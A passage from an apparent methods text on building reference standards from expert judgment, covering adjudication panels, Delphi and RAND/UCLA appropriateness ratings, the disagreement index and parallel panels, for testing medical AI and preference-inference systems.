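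That caution matters most for systems that learn from experts. A system trained to reproduce experts' decisions will tend to reproduce their mistakes too, so when the majority is wrong, the system is probably wrong in the same way. It could then agree with the majority much more often than it is right. The same problem may affect the sentence data, because language models for that task generally learn from human labels. Where experts disagree about values, there may be no right answer for either result to refer to. If one doctor accepts a small risk to get a patient out of intensive care and another doesn't, both may have judged the patient's condition correctly.

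High agreement also doesn't show that experts are accurate. In the pneumonia example, any two of the uninformed readers would agree about every patient but be right about only 150 of the 1,000. Two perfect readers would agree just as often. Xu and colleagues' formula gives both groups the same maximum accuracy, 100%.

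## Adjudication panels and the effect of who sits on them

Developers who don't trust a single expert's answers usually ask several experts about each case. They then need a rule for resolving disagreements, a process researchers call adjudication. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe three common procedures: a majority vote, a further expert who breaks ties, and discussion until everyone agrees. A minority view's chance of prevailing depends heavily on which procedure is used.

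### Three ways to settle a disagreement

In a majority vote, three or more experts answer independently, and the most common answer becomes the standard. Suppose two of three doctors would move the woman who came off the ventilator to a general ward, and the third would keep her another night. The standard becomes the general ward, and nobody asks the third doctor why she disagreed. If she noticed something in the chart that the others missed, it is lost along with her opinion.

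With a tie-breaker, two experts answer independently and a third, usually more senior, decides where they differ. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested AI on the records of people with myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, used this procedure to settle questions about each patient. One senior haematologist decided the cases where the two annotators disagreed or only one had answered. The test dropped any question that both annotators declined to answer, or that the haematologist also declined, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

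Under this procedure, the senior expert settles every disagreement between annotators, so all the contested answers in the standard come from one person. If the haematologist favours early treatment, a system has to favour it too to score well on those cases, although the paper's subtitle calls the standard "expert consensus". Some arbiters also see the earlier answers before they decide, as the radiologist did in *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization*, a test of software that looks for growths in the lung. Seeing them helps the arbiter find what one reader missed, but it may also bias the arbiter towards one of the readings.

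In the third procedure, the experts answer independently and then discuss their disagreements until all of them accept one answer. A lone dissenter can persuade the others, but one who is tired, junior or bad at arguing may end up agreeing with them, and the final record will look the same as if all three had agreed from the start.

### What discussion added to a majority vote

Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion on photographs of the retina, where diabetes can damage the blood vessels. Doctors grade this damage in five steps from none to "proliferative". Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs, then met to discuss every one on which they had disagreed. After discussion, they graded 210 photographs as showing moderate or worse disease. Each specialist had originally identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote had identified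 88.1%. The other 25 photographs were classed as moderate or worse only because of the discussion.

For 80 photographs, a majority of the specialists had seen no disease at all but the panel eventually found some. The specialists discussed only photographs on which they disagreed, so in each of the 80 the third specialist must have seen something and persuaded the other two. A majority vote would have recorded all 80 eyes as healthy. Altogether, the discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs and raised it on 97 of them. (It could not help with a lesion that all three had missed, because nobody brought it up.)

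The specialists' own scores are somewhat inflated, since they helped to set the standard. Three ophthalmologists who were not on the panel provide a fairer comparison. Each caught about 75% or 76% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote caught 83.8%. If each had missed cases independently of the other two, a majority vote would have caught about 85%. Their misses therefore overlapped only a little more than chance would predict, which suggests that many came from oversight rather than from cases that everybody found hard.

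A retina specialist then looked for the cause of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority and the panel. The most common, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% came from artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that looked like lesions, and 16% from disputes over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. The distinction matters because, in an otherwise healthy eye, a microaneurysm is graded as mild and a haemorrhage as moderate. The panel's grade was higher in 63 of the 69 cases caused by a missed microaneurysm. In the disputes over red dots, it was higher 16 times and lower 14 times, which seems to reflect different judgments about an unclear boundary more than oversights by one group.

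The choice of standard also affected how accurate the algorithm seemed. Krause and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen one without the disease. For moderate or worse disease, an older model had an AUC of 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades, while the new model had an AUC of 0.986 against both.

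The difference was larger for mild disease. When the researchers gave the model sharper images, its AUC rose by only about 0.01 against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. In the older, blurrier images, a microaneurysm could take up a single pixel or less. The majority vote often missed microaneurysms too, so detecting them did little to raise the model's score against that vote. Developers who had only the majority vote might have concluded that sharper images offered little benefit.

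### A standard finer than everyday practice

Besides finding overlooked lesions, the panel partly created the standard it was supposed to report. Krause and colleagues write that the specialists began with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began, and that the official definitions left grey areas. Many of their disagreements disappeared after they agreed on more precise definitions. Each specialist later said they had worked more precisely than doctors typically do in everyday practice.

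The clearest example concerns swelling at the centre of the retina, which the panel judged by the fatty deposits it leaves behind. Some of the specialists had been referring patients with deposits anywhere within two disc diameters of the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye). The protocol for the test photographs set the limit at one disc diameter, so the panel applied that limit and reassessed every photograph that might be affected. For the separate photographs used to tune the algorithm, the adjudicated standard was two. The same eye could therefore need a referral in one set and not in the other, even if nobody misread the photograph. A wider limit sends more people to a specialist and misses fewer who need one, so choosing a limit involves the kind of trade-off that a system for inferring preferences is meant to learn. An ophthalmologist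 who had no contact with the panel could not have known which limit it had chosen.

### Many panels from four radiologists

*Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2009) shows how much a standard can depend on the panel. Four experienced chest radiologists independently marked lung nodules (small growths that are sometimes cancer) at least 3 mm across on 25 CT scans. Three of them marked 63, 62 and 54 nodules, and the fourth marked 20. The researchers then formed every possible panel of two or three radiologists and combined the members' marks using several rules. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89, depending on the panel and the rule. The researchers also tested the radiologists left off each panel against that panel's standard. On average, these radiologists had found between 51.0% and 83.2% of the "true" nodules, depending on the rule.

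Those ranges mix two effects, because the panels differed both in who sat on them and in how many members had to agree. The rule alone makes a large difference. The table scores A's 63 marks against a panel of B, C and D under three rules. (The counts follow from the published percentages.)

| A nodule is "true" if | "True" nodules | Found by A | A's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of the three marked it | 78 | 50 (64%) | 13 |
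| at least two marked it | 43 | 35 (81%) | 28 |
| all three marked it | 15 | 15 (100%) | 48 |

A's marks are the same in every row. Under the first rule, A appears to be a careful reader who misses a third of the nodules. Under the last, A appears to miss none but to raise three false alarms for every nodule found.

The number of nodules a panel identifies also depends on who sits on it, even when the rule stays the same. With a majority vote, the three panels that included C identified 42, 43 and 44 nodules, and the panel without C identified 57. Replacing one radiologist could therefore increase the count by about a third. C found 29.8% of the 57, whereas the other three radiologists each found between 77% and 81% of the nodules identified by the panels that tested them. C may have applied a stricter definition of a nodule rather than read the scans poorly. Against a panel of three radiologists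 like C, the other three would have seemed to raise many false alarms.

### Showing radiologists each other's marks

The Lung Image Database Consortium, which the US National Cancer Institute set up to give developers a public collection of scans, chose not to require its radiologists to agree. Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, describe its procedure on the first 30 scans. Four radiologists at different hospitals first read each scan alone. Each then saw everyone's marks, with colleagues' names removed, and could add, delete or change their own. The database kept all four final opinions.

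*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) Data Collection Process for Nodule Detection* (2007) calls a consensus panel "neither feasible nor desirable". It would presumably have been hard to arrange, with senior radiologists at five institutions and several hundred scans planned. Armato and colleagues also considered a single "truth" about nodules unattainable, and they wanted to find as many candidates as possible. If the database keeps every opinion, one developer can train a system to find only the nodules that all four radiologists marked, another can use every nodule that anyone marked, and a third can treat the number of marks as a rough probability. A forced consensus would have discarded the information developers need to choose among these approaches.

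The radiologists agreed more after seeing each other's marks, but their agreement was still limited. On the first reading, 71 nodules were marked by at least one radiologist and 24 by all four. On the second, the figures were 59 and 27, and average pairwise kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.39. Seventeen nodules were still marked by only one radiologist, even though the other three had been shown each spot and had decided that it was too small, not a nodule, or not worth marking. These disagreements were therefore much more likely than those after the first reading to be real differences of opinion rather than oversights.

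On the second look, radiologists also swapped positions on 29 lesions. In each case, the only radiologist who had marked the lesion deleted the mark after seeing that no colleague had made one, while at least one colleague saw the mark and added their own. Each may have found the other's reading persuasive, but it is at least as likely that some were deferring to their colleagues. Armato and colleagues noticed that some radiologists changed their marks more readily than others, so the more reluctant ones may have had more influence on the final data.

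Plain mistakes survived both readings. A companion paper, also titled *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* (2007), describes a check of 100 scans for marks that looked like errors. The researchers found 105 and sent each back to the radiologist responsible, asking whether it was intentional. The radiologists changed 101 of them, and 21 lesions were no longer classed as nodules. A check like this can remove mistakes without pressuring anyone to adopt a colleague's opinion.

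### Discussion in writing

Face-to-face discussion has its own problems. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) watched three sleep technologists settle disagreements in person. The technologists joked about each other's grading styles and sometimes favoured whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. The researchers therefore built a website where experts take turns arguing in writing under pseudonyms.

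The task was to divide a night's sleep into stages. A recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity is cut into 30-second windows, and an expert labels each one as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. Schaekermann and colleagues recruited 36 experts, put them in 12 panels of three, and gave each panel one patient's overnight recording. Panel members first labelled every window alone, and disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). They then took turns reviewing those windows. Each saw the others' current labels and any reasons given so far, chose a label again, and had to cite at least one rule from the field's guidelines to support it. After all three had taken a turn, 1,667 windows (37% of those in dispute) were still unresolved.

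That 37% doesn't measure how much of the disagreement could not be resolved. The first expert to review saw the others' labels but no reasons, because nobody had given any yet, and had no second turn to respond to them. More rounds might have settled more windows. Some experts may also have given way without being convinced. "Sometimes I still disagreed," one participant wrote. "Other times I changed my perspective."

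Schaekermann and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting disagreement was whether the experts had cited different features of the recording, above all slow brain waves. Differences in the experts' experience or location were weaker predictors. But the result partly follows from the scoring guidelines, which define the deepest stage of sleep by its slow waves. Two experts who still disagree about whether a patient has reached that stage will almost inevitably cite different features.

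The discussions changed the share of the night labelled as REM sleep, which doctors use in diagnosis and treatment. The changes ranged from a 7.5-point fall to a 1.4-point rise, with a fall on average. It is hard to tell whether the new figures were better, because only one panel studied each patient, and a second might have changed the figure by a different amount.

### Why one panel can't show its own reproducibility

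A panel that talks until it agrees will always show perfect agreement, so its agreement doesn't show whether other experts would have reached the same answer. Reconvening the same people doesn't help much, because they may remember the cases and will certainly remember the definitions they settled on. The Spearman–Brown formula can't estimate the panel's reliability either, because it assumes that raters' errors are independent, and discussion is meant to make raters influence each other.

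Even without discussion, a clear result from one panel can depend on who happened to be on it. If 60% of a profession would discharge a patient and 40% would not, two separate panels of three, each reporting its majority vote as a single answer, would reach opposite answers 46% of the time. Miller, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2004), in *Gold standards and expert panels*, point out that the usual confidence intervals leave this variation out, and suggest estimating it by repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the experts available. This improvement takes little effort, but it can only draw on experts who have already been recruited.

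The direct test is to give the same cases to two panels that never communicate. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues did this with 1,100 chest X-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). Three radiologists from one group and three from another read each X-ray alone. Each panel then settled its differences through anonymous written comments. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between two individual radiologists, between the two panels' majority votes, and between the two panels after discussion.

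| Finding | Two radiologists | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy patch in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lung | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Voting helped with every finding. Discussion then helped a good deal with fractures and fluid and hardly at all with the rest. Yet inside the panels, discussion seemed to work very well, and two rounds resolved 88% of disagreements. On one X-ray with a possible collapsed lung, both panels talked the matter through and came to opposite conclusions. The second panel was also readier to report abnormalities. After discussion it recorded between 25 and 66 more positive X-rays than the first for every finding except fractures. The members of each panel had moved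 towards each other without moving towards the other panel. (The fall for nodules is partly an artefact. The second panel more often answered "hedge", which the researchers counted as a nodule.)

Panels sometimes agree closely with each other. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs, one panel in person and four remotely. The remote panels' weighted kappas with the in-person panel ranged from 0.921 to 0.963, far closer agreement than any in the X-ray study. Retinopathy grades depend largely on whether particular lesions are present, which may be easier to settle than whether a lung looks hazy.

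However, weighted kappa penalizes near misses only lightly, and most screening photographs show healthy eyes. In the data from Krause and colleagues, the specialists' majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the adjudicated grades but still missed 12% of the moderate or worse cases. The five panels could therefore have disagreed about a fair number of patients who needed a referral.

### What discussion can settle and what it can only override

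Duggan and colleagues sort the radiologists' disagreements into three types: failing to notice something, differing over whether it is pronounced enough to count, and differing over what it is. Almost all disagreements about fractures were of the first type. If one radiologist in three had spotted a broken rib, the other two generally agreed as soon as they were shown it. When the researchers skipped discussion and counted a fracture as present if any of the three had marked it, the two panels agreed at 0.75, as well as they did after discussion. The same rule made agreement worse for cloudy patches, where the lone radiologist had often seen the same thing as the others but interpreted it differently.

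Discussion also works when one expert has information that the others lack. On one of the X-rays, two radiologists thought the heart was a normal size, but they changed their minds when the third measured it against the width of the chest and told them the result. Some of the sleep technologists' disputes ended without argument once they adjusted the display. Supplying the information beforehand would often take less effort, as the HealthBench results of Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest.

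When panelists disagree because a definition is vague, they can settle the matter through discussion only by choosing a definition. Their choice may be sensible, but another panel could agree just as unanimously on a different one. Duggan and colleagues recommend clarifying such thresholds in advance. A developer should also publish them with the standard, so that anyone who disagrees with the system's answers can check whether their disagreement is with the definition.

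Experts can agree on the facts and still disagree because their values differ. Suppose the doctors who disagree about the woman in intensive care both put the chance that she will have to come back at 4%, and both know that a patient waiting for surgery needs her bed. One considers the risk acceptable and the other doesn't. They have nothing left to notice, measure or define that would settle the disagreement. If the panel has to give one answer, one doctor must give way. If it is the more cautious one, that doctor may well still keep the next such patient overnight. The psychiatrists who graded AI answers about mental health had discussed the scales beforehand, and A and C still applied different rules. Further discussion could have produced a common score for each answer, but that score would have hidden their disagreement about what a good answer is.

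A developer can look for such cases by keeping each expert's first answer, recording the reason for any change, and asking the expert again in private some weeks later. An expert who missed a fracture until someone pointed it out should still see it when asked again. A doctor who returns to a first answer of keeping the patient overnight was probably outvoted rather than persuaded. If a system trained on that doctor's decisions also recommends another night, scoring it against the panel's consensus counts the recommendation as an error, even though the system inferred the doctor's preference correctly.

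## Delphi consensus and ratings of appropriateness

When a panel adjudicates individual patients, it decides what should have happened to them, but nobody can be sure what it would decide about the next patient. Researchers can instead ask experts in advance for a general rule, such as one for when patients are ready to leave intensive care. The main ways of doing this in medicine are the Delphi study and its descendant, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. Developers can compare the resulting rules with the rule a system has inferred.

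### How a Delphi study runs

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to forecast political, military and technological events. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) defines the method by anonymity, repeated rounds of voting, and controlled feedback between rounds.

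The organisers first recruit a panel, which can be large and international because nobody has to travel. In the traditional version, the panellists propose statements in their own words in the first round, and the organisers merge these into a questionnaire. Many "modified" Delphi studies begin instead with statements drawn from published research. The panellists then rate each statement alone, often from 1 to 9. Before the next round, the organisers send each panellist their own ratings and a summary of the group's.

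Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) write in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* that Delphi rounds continue until opinions converge or the answers stop changing much. If opinion settles at 60% in favour, organisers who stop when answers are stable will report a lasting split, while those waiting for consensus will ask again, giving the statement another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose consensus requires approval from at least 16 of 20 experts, and each expert independently has a 75% chance of approving the statement in every round. The statement would reach consensus in any one round 41% of the time, but in at least one of three rounds 80% of the time. Real panellists remember their earlier answers, so the effect would be smaller.

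Dropouts can also create a consensus. If 20 experts vote 14 to 6, or 70%, they fall short of an 80% threshold. If three dissenters then don't return for the next round, the vote becomes 14 to 3, or 82%, and the statement passes although nobody has changed their mind.

Anonymity does protect panellists from the kind of deference the sleep technologists showed to whoever seemed most expert. A Delphi study also records the numerical ratings from every round, so the organisers can see who changed their ratings and by how much, which they could rarely do after a conversation.

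### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often doctors operated on people who didn't need surgery. They suspected that these operations explained some of the variation in practice between regions. But Fitch and colleagues report that the early studies found the share of inappropriate procedures was no higher where doctors performed more procedures.

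Clinical trials rarely cover the full range of patients, so the researchers need a broader standard to judge appropriateness. They begin by reviewing the evidence and listing scenarios that combine the facts a doctor would consider. One scenario describes a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, two diseased coronary arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Past lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to over 3,000 for cataract surgery.

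A panel of 7 to 15 experts, traditionally nine, rates the procedure for each scenario. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. The panellists are told to imagine an average patient seeing an average doctor in an average hospital, and to ignore cost. A 5 can mean either that the benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist can't judge.

After rating the list at home, the panellists meet for a day or two. Each has a form showing the whole group's ratings of every scenario, with their own marked. A moderator directs the discussion towards scenarios with scattered ratings. Sometimes the panellists discover that they were picturing different patients. One heart panel split its single category for negative and inconclusive stress tests in two because the panellists thought differently about the two results. The panellists then rate every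 scenario again, individually, without having to agree. By contrast, the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health kept panels behind closed doors until they had agreed on a statement, which often produced what Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016) call a "lowest common denominator" in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*.

Finally, the researchers classify each scenario by its median rating. They label the procedure appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panellists disagree widely, the scenario counts as uncertain whatever the median.

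The table shows some of the median ratings that a European panel of 14 gave gastroscopy (passing a camera into the stomach) for people with unusual chest pain and no known heart disease.

| | Acid-reflux treatment not tried | Tried without relief | Tried with relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart not yet tested | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heart tests normal | 5, with disagreement | 8 | 3, with disagreement |

The median of 3 in the last cell would normally make gastroscopy inappropriate. But the scenario counts as uncertain because eight panellists rated it between 1 and 3 and five rated it 7 or 8.

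### The disagreement index

In early studies, a nine-member panel disagreed if at least three members gave ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three gave ratings of 7 to 9. This rule was awkward to adapt to other panel sizes, so researchers in Madrid devised a continuous measure. It starts from the interpercentile range (IPR), the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and compares this with the range needed for disagreement (IPRAS):

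IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint of the two percentiles)

disagreement index = IPR / IPRAS

An index above 1 means disagreement. The second term in IPRAS allows a wider spread when the ratings are towards one end of the scale. Ratings spread from 6 to 9 are mostly on the same side, whereas an equal spread around 5 reaches towards both ends. The researchers chose 2.35 and 1.5 because they best reproduced the older rule.

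Two hypothetical panels of nine raters have the same median rating. When nine ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, the 30th percentile is four tenths of the way from the third rating to the fourth, and the 70th percentile is six tenths of the way from the sixth to the seventh.

| | Clustered panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 |
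| Median | 7 | 7 |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 7 and 8 | 2.4 and 8 |
| IPR | 1 | 5.6 |
| Midpoint | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| IPRAS | 2.35 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 6.10 | 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.65 |
| Disagreement index | 0.16 | 2.11 |
| Category | Appropriate | Uncertain |

A developer who saw only the medians would treat the two scenarios alike and mark a system wrong for agreeing with four of the nine experts on the split panel.

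### How the definition can create consensus

The index excludes the lowest and highest 30% of ratings, so a small minority can have no effect on it. If seven panellists rate a procedure 9 and two rate it 1, the 30th and 70th percentiles are both 9 and the index is 0, the same as for a unanimous panel. If one of the seven rates it 1 instead, the index rises to 1.01.

Other definitions would treat the seven-to-two panel differently. Its 78% approval would count as consensus under a 75% threshold, but not under the 90% threshold used in the Delphi study on intensive-care discharge. One early RAND definition counted any panel with both a 1 and a 9 as disagreeing. RAND researchers later settled on a definition that would count this panel as agreeing, because no more than two ratings fall outside the top third of the scale.

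Fitch and colleagues give an example in which eight of 12 panellists rated a procedure between 1 and 3 and the other four rated it 7 or 8. The index is 0.93, so the procedure counts as inappropriate "without disagreement". They prefer this result to the older rule's because two thirds of the panel rated the procedure inappropriate. That is reasonable for a guideline, which has to make a recommendation, but less so for testing a system that learned from one of the four panellists in the minority.

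The wording of the statements matters too. In *Post-acute phase and sequelae management of epidermal necrolysis*, Ingen-Housz-Oro, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) asked experts about follow-up care for a severe drug reaction in which the skin detaches. They invited 77 people, and 52 from 18 countries took part. They reported that all 54 statements met their criterion for consensus, an index below 1, in the first round. They therefore held no second round, so the panellists never received the feedback that Logullo and colleagues treat as a defining feature of Delphi.

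Some statements were hard to reject, such as the one that a social worker should be involved "if needed", which received a median of 9 and an index of 0. A harder question was whether to advise against corneal transplants, which could make the disease flare up. The median was 5, and this counted as consensus because the ratings were not spread widely enough to cross the threshold. The experts had in effect agreed that the matter was uncertain. The steering committee dropped this statement and three other uncertain ones, so testing a system only on the 50 remaining statements would miss the questions experts were least sure about.

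### Comparing the panel's rule with a system's

An adjudicated case can show only whether a system matched the panel on one patient. With a table of scenarios, a developer can change one fact at a time and check whether the system's recommendation changes as the panel's ratings do. In the gastroscopy table, when reflux treatment has failed, normal heart tests raise the median rating from 2 to 8. A system that had inferred these experts' preferences should therefore recommend gastroscopy much more readily after normal heart tests. If its recommendation stays the same, the developer knows which fact to investigate, which a match rate over a mixed group of patients would not show.

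Researchers at Erasmus University in Rotterdam built software that makes a similar comparison for doctors. A urologist enters the details of a man with an enlarged prostate, chooses a treatment, and sees how the panel rated the options. For one man over 70 with severe symptoms, the panel considered both surgery and drugs called alpha-blockers appropriate, and another drug, finasteride, inappropriate. A urologist who chose either surgery or alpha-blockers would agree with the panel.

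The software also includes a statistical model fitted to the panel's ratings of all the scenarios, to smooth out stray ratings. In this case, it gives a 96% probability that a repeat of the rating process would again rate surgery as appropriate. The model is itself an inferred preference, learned from one panel's ratings, so the 96% estimate can't account for how much another panel might differ.

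The system's rule can differ from the panel's even when the system has correctly inferred its experts' preferences. The system may have learned from decisions made when beds were short, while the panellists imagined an average hospital. Matching a real patient to a scenario also takes judgment. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient's angina is severe, much as the HealthBench physicians disagreed over written criteria.

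For some procedures, the panel adds a round to rate necessity. An appropriate procedure is necessary if it has a reasonable chance of bringing more than a small benefit and it would be improper not to offer it. A developer can use the categories together to determine which recommendations should count as errors.

| Panel's category | System recommends the procedure | System doesn't recommend it |
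|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Acceptable | Error |
| Appropriate but not necessary | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Uncertain | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Inappropriate | Error | Acceptable |

In an uncertain scenario, neither choice should count as an error, because the panel either found the two about equally good or failed to agree. But if the system is supposed to act for one particular doctor, it could still make the wrong choice when the panellists split between 2 and 8, because that doctor may well have a firm view. If the panellists gave ratings near 5, the doctor may not mind either way.

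### Parallel panels

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether another panel would have written the same rules. They ran three panels at once for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three for hysterectomy. Medical societies nominated the experts, and the researchers assigned them to nine-member panels by stratified random sampling. All the panels for a procedure rated the same scenarios.

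| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularization inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is revascularization necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The first and last kappas are almost the same, although the heart panels agreed far more often. Agreement of about 95% with a kappa of 0.52 implies that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, which would happen if each panel rated revascularization inappropriate in only 5% or 6% of the scenarios. By the same reasoning, the hysterectomy panels would have rated the operation inappropriate in over a third of theirs, so they would have agreed much less often by chance. Fitch and colleagues suspect that stronger trial evidence on heart treatment also helped the heart panels agree.

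Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's rules to patients who had actually had the procedures. The proportion of cases judged inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, while the proportion judged necessary varied by only 20%. A developer who tested a system against these rules could therefore find twice as many unnecessary recommendations with one panel as with another, but the count of missed necessary procedures would vary less. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the method was "far from perfect" and should not by itself direct the care of individual patients.

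Shekelle later co-wrote the review *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012). The two verdicts are compatible because the review is about measuring overuse and underuse, where mistakes about individual scenarios may partly cancel out, but not for a patient whose scenario one panel considers appropriate and another inappropriate.

Online panels have similar trouble. In *Conducting Online Expert panels*, researchers used random sampling to form four panels and asked each which of 11 features belonged in the definition of continuous quality improvement, a way of managing health services. All four panels agreed on only five features, three to include and two to leave out, and the four-way kappa was 0.36. The larger panels agreed with each other somewhat more than the smaller ones did (0.38 against 0.24). *Engaging Patients and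 Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases*, a protocol for a later study, notes that both online and in-person panels rarely achieve more than moderate reproducibility.

Later evidence can also test a panel's rules. In 1984, a panel rated the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear the main artery in the neck, when only one randomized trial existed. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. This is impressive, but those scenarios covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and the ratings for the rest remained untested. The trials also support the panel's predictions about benefits and harms more than its judgment of how much risk a benefit is worth.

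### Specialists and the procedures they perform

Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more highly than those who don't. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, a panel rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Vascular surgeons gave it an average appropriateness rating of 5.1 over 782 scenarios, while the other doctors averaged 4.5. For necessity, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

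A one-point difference between specialties can make a scenario's category depend on who is on the panel. Suppose every surgeon rates an operation 7 and every other doctor rates it 6. A nine-member panel with five surgeons has a median of 7, which makes the operation appropriate. With four surgeons, the median is 6 and the operation is uncertain. The disagreement index would not detect this, because 6 and 7 are so close together.

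Fitch and colleagues cite work by Leape, Coulter and others in which panels drawn from one specialty rated more scenarios appropriate than mixed panels did. Coulter compared panels on spinal manipulation for back pain. On mixed panels, the doctors who performed the procedure gave the highest ratings, followed by those in related specialties and then primary care doctors. As with the surgeons and regions in Vermont, these differences need not come from values. Surgeons may know better how well an operation works, or may be too optimistic about it, and they also earn their living by operating.

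Fitch and colleagues recommend mixed panels, but organisers have to choose the mixture. An American heart panel had three surgeons, three cardiologists who performed invasive procedures, one cardiologist who did not, and two general internists. A Spanish panel had four surgeons, four cardiologists of each kind, and no internists, because internists in Spain did not take part in these decisions. Each mixture was reasonable for its country, but a system tested against the American panel's rules might score differently against the Spanish panel's.

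The manual also advises organisers to avoid "highly domineering individuals" and people with rigid views on the subject. This probably improves the meeting, but if the experts with rigid views hold a minority position, leaving them out will make the profession look more united than it is.

### Information or conformity

The panellists' specialties are only one influence on the result. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) also considers the make-up of the group and the consensus process, including the step where panellists learn what their colleagues think.

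*Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* compared the two rounds of the RAND/UCLA method. Agreement increased. Most ratings of appropriateness stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to definite. The panellists may have learned something at the meeting, such as the result of a trial, or realised they had misread a scenario. They may also have moved because they were outnumbered, which would produce the same rise in agreement.

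In a Delphi study whose feedback contains only numbers, panellists who change their ratings do so without hearing anyone's reasons. Changing a rating can still be sensible on a question of fact. If 18 of 20 colleagues expect a drug to cause bleeding, they may know of cases that the other two have not seen. But a doctor can learn much less from their ratings about how much risk of bleeding to accept for a given benefit. An expert who moves towards the group on that question may just be conforming.

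Parallel panels can test whether panellists change their ratings mainly because feedback gives them facts or mainly because they conform. If it is the facts, separate panels should move closer to one another between rounds. If it is conformity, each panel should move towards its own first majority, so that agreement grows within panels but not between them. Duggan and colleagues saw something like the second pattern for several findings on chest X-rays. Organisers could also give reasons to half the panellists and only numbers to the rest, then compare how many in each half change their ratings.

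### What a consensus report should disclose

The ACCORD guideline was written because researchers often describe consensus methods poorly. Logullo and colleagues ask authors to name the method in the title and explain why they needed a consensus exercise rather than another approach. They also ask authors to specify any changes to the Delphi method, disclose their materials, procedures, staff and funding, and discuss possible biases. ACCORD covers only reporting, so a study can follow it and still use a consensus threshold that hides a large minority.

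Developers who plan to test a system against a consensus need to know the threshold for consensus and whether the organisers set it before seeing any ratings. They also need the full distribution of ratings in each round, the earlier votes of anyone who dropped out, and the statements the organisers discarded. The developers in the earlier example could then see that a vote of 14 to 3 had begun as 14 to 6, and could treat the statement as contested.

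## Modelling each expert separately

Panels and Delphi studies try to settle experts' disagreements before anyone tests a system. Developers can instead leave the disagreements in the data and build a model that accounts for them. A pooled model, the simplest kind, doesn't account for them because it treats all the answers as if they came from one expert.

Suppose half of a hospital's doctors choose plan A over plan B 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Each plan is chosen in half the comparisons, so a pooled Bradley–Terry model infers that v(A) and v(B) are equal. But v(A) − v(B) is about 2.2 for half the doctors and −2.2 for the rest. Whichever plan the pooled model recommends, it matches a random doctor's choice 50% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that accounts for which half the doctor belongs to.

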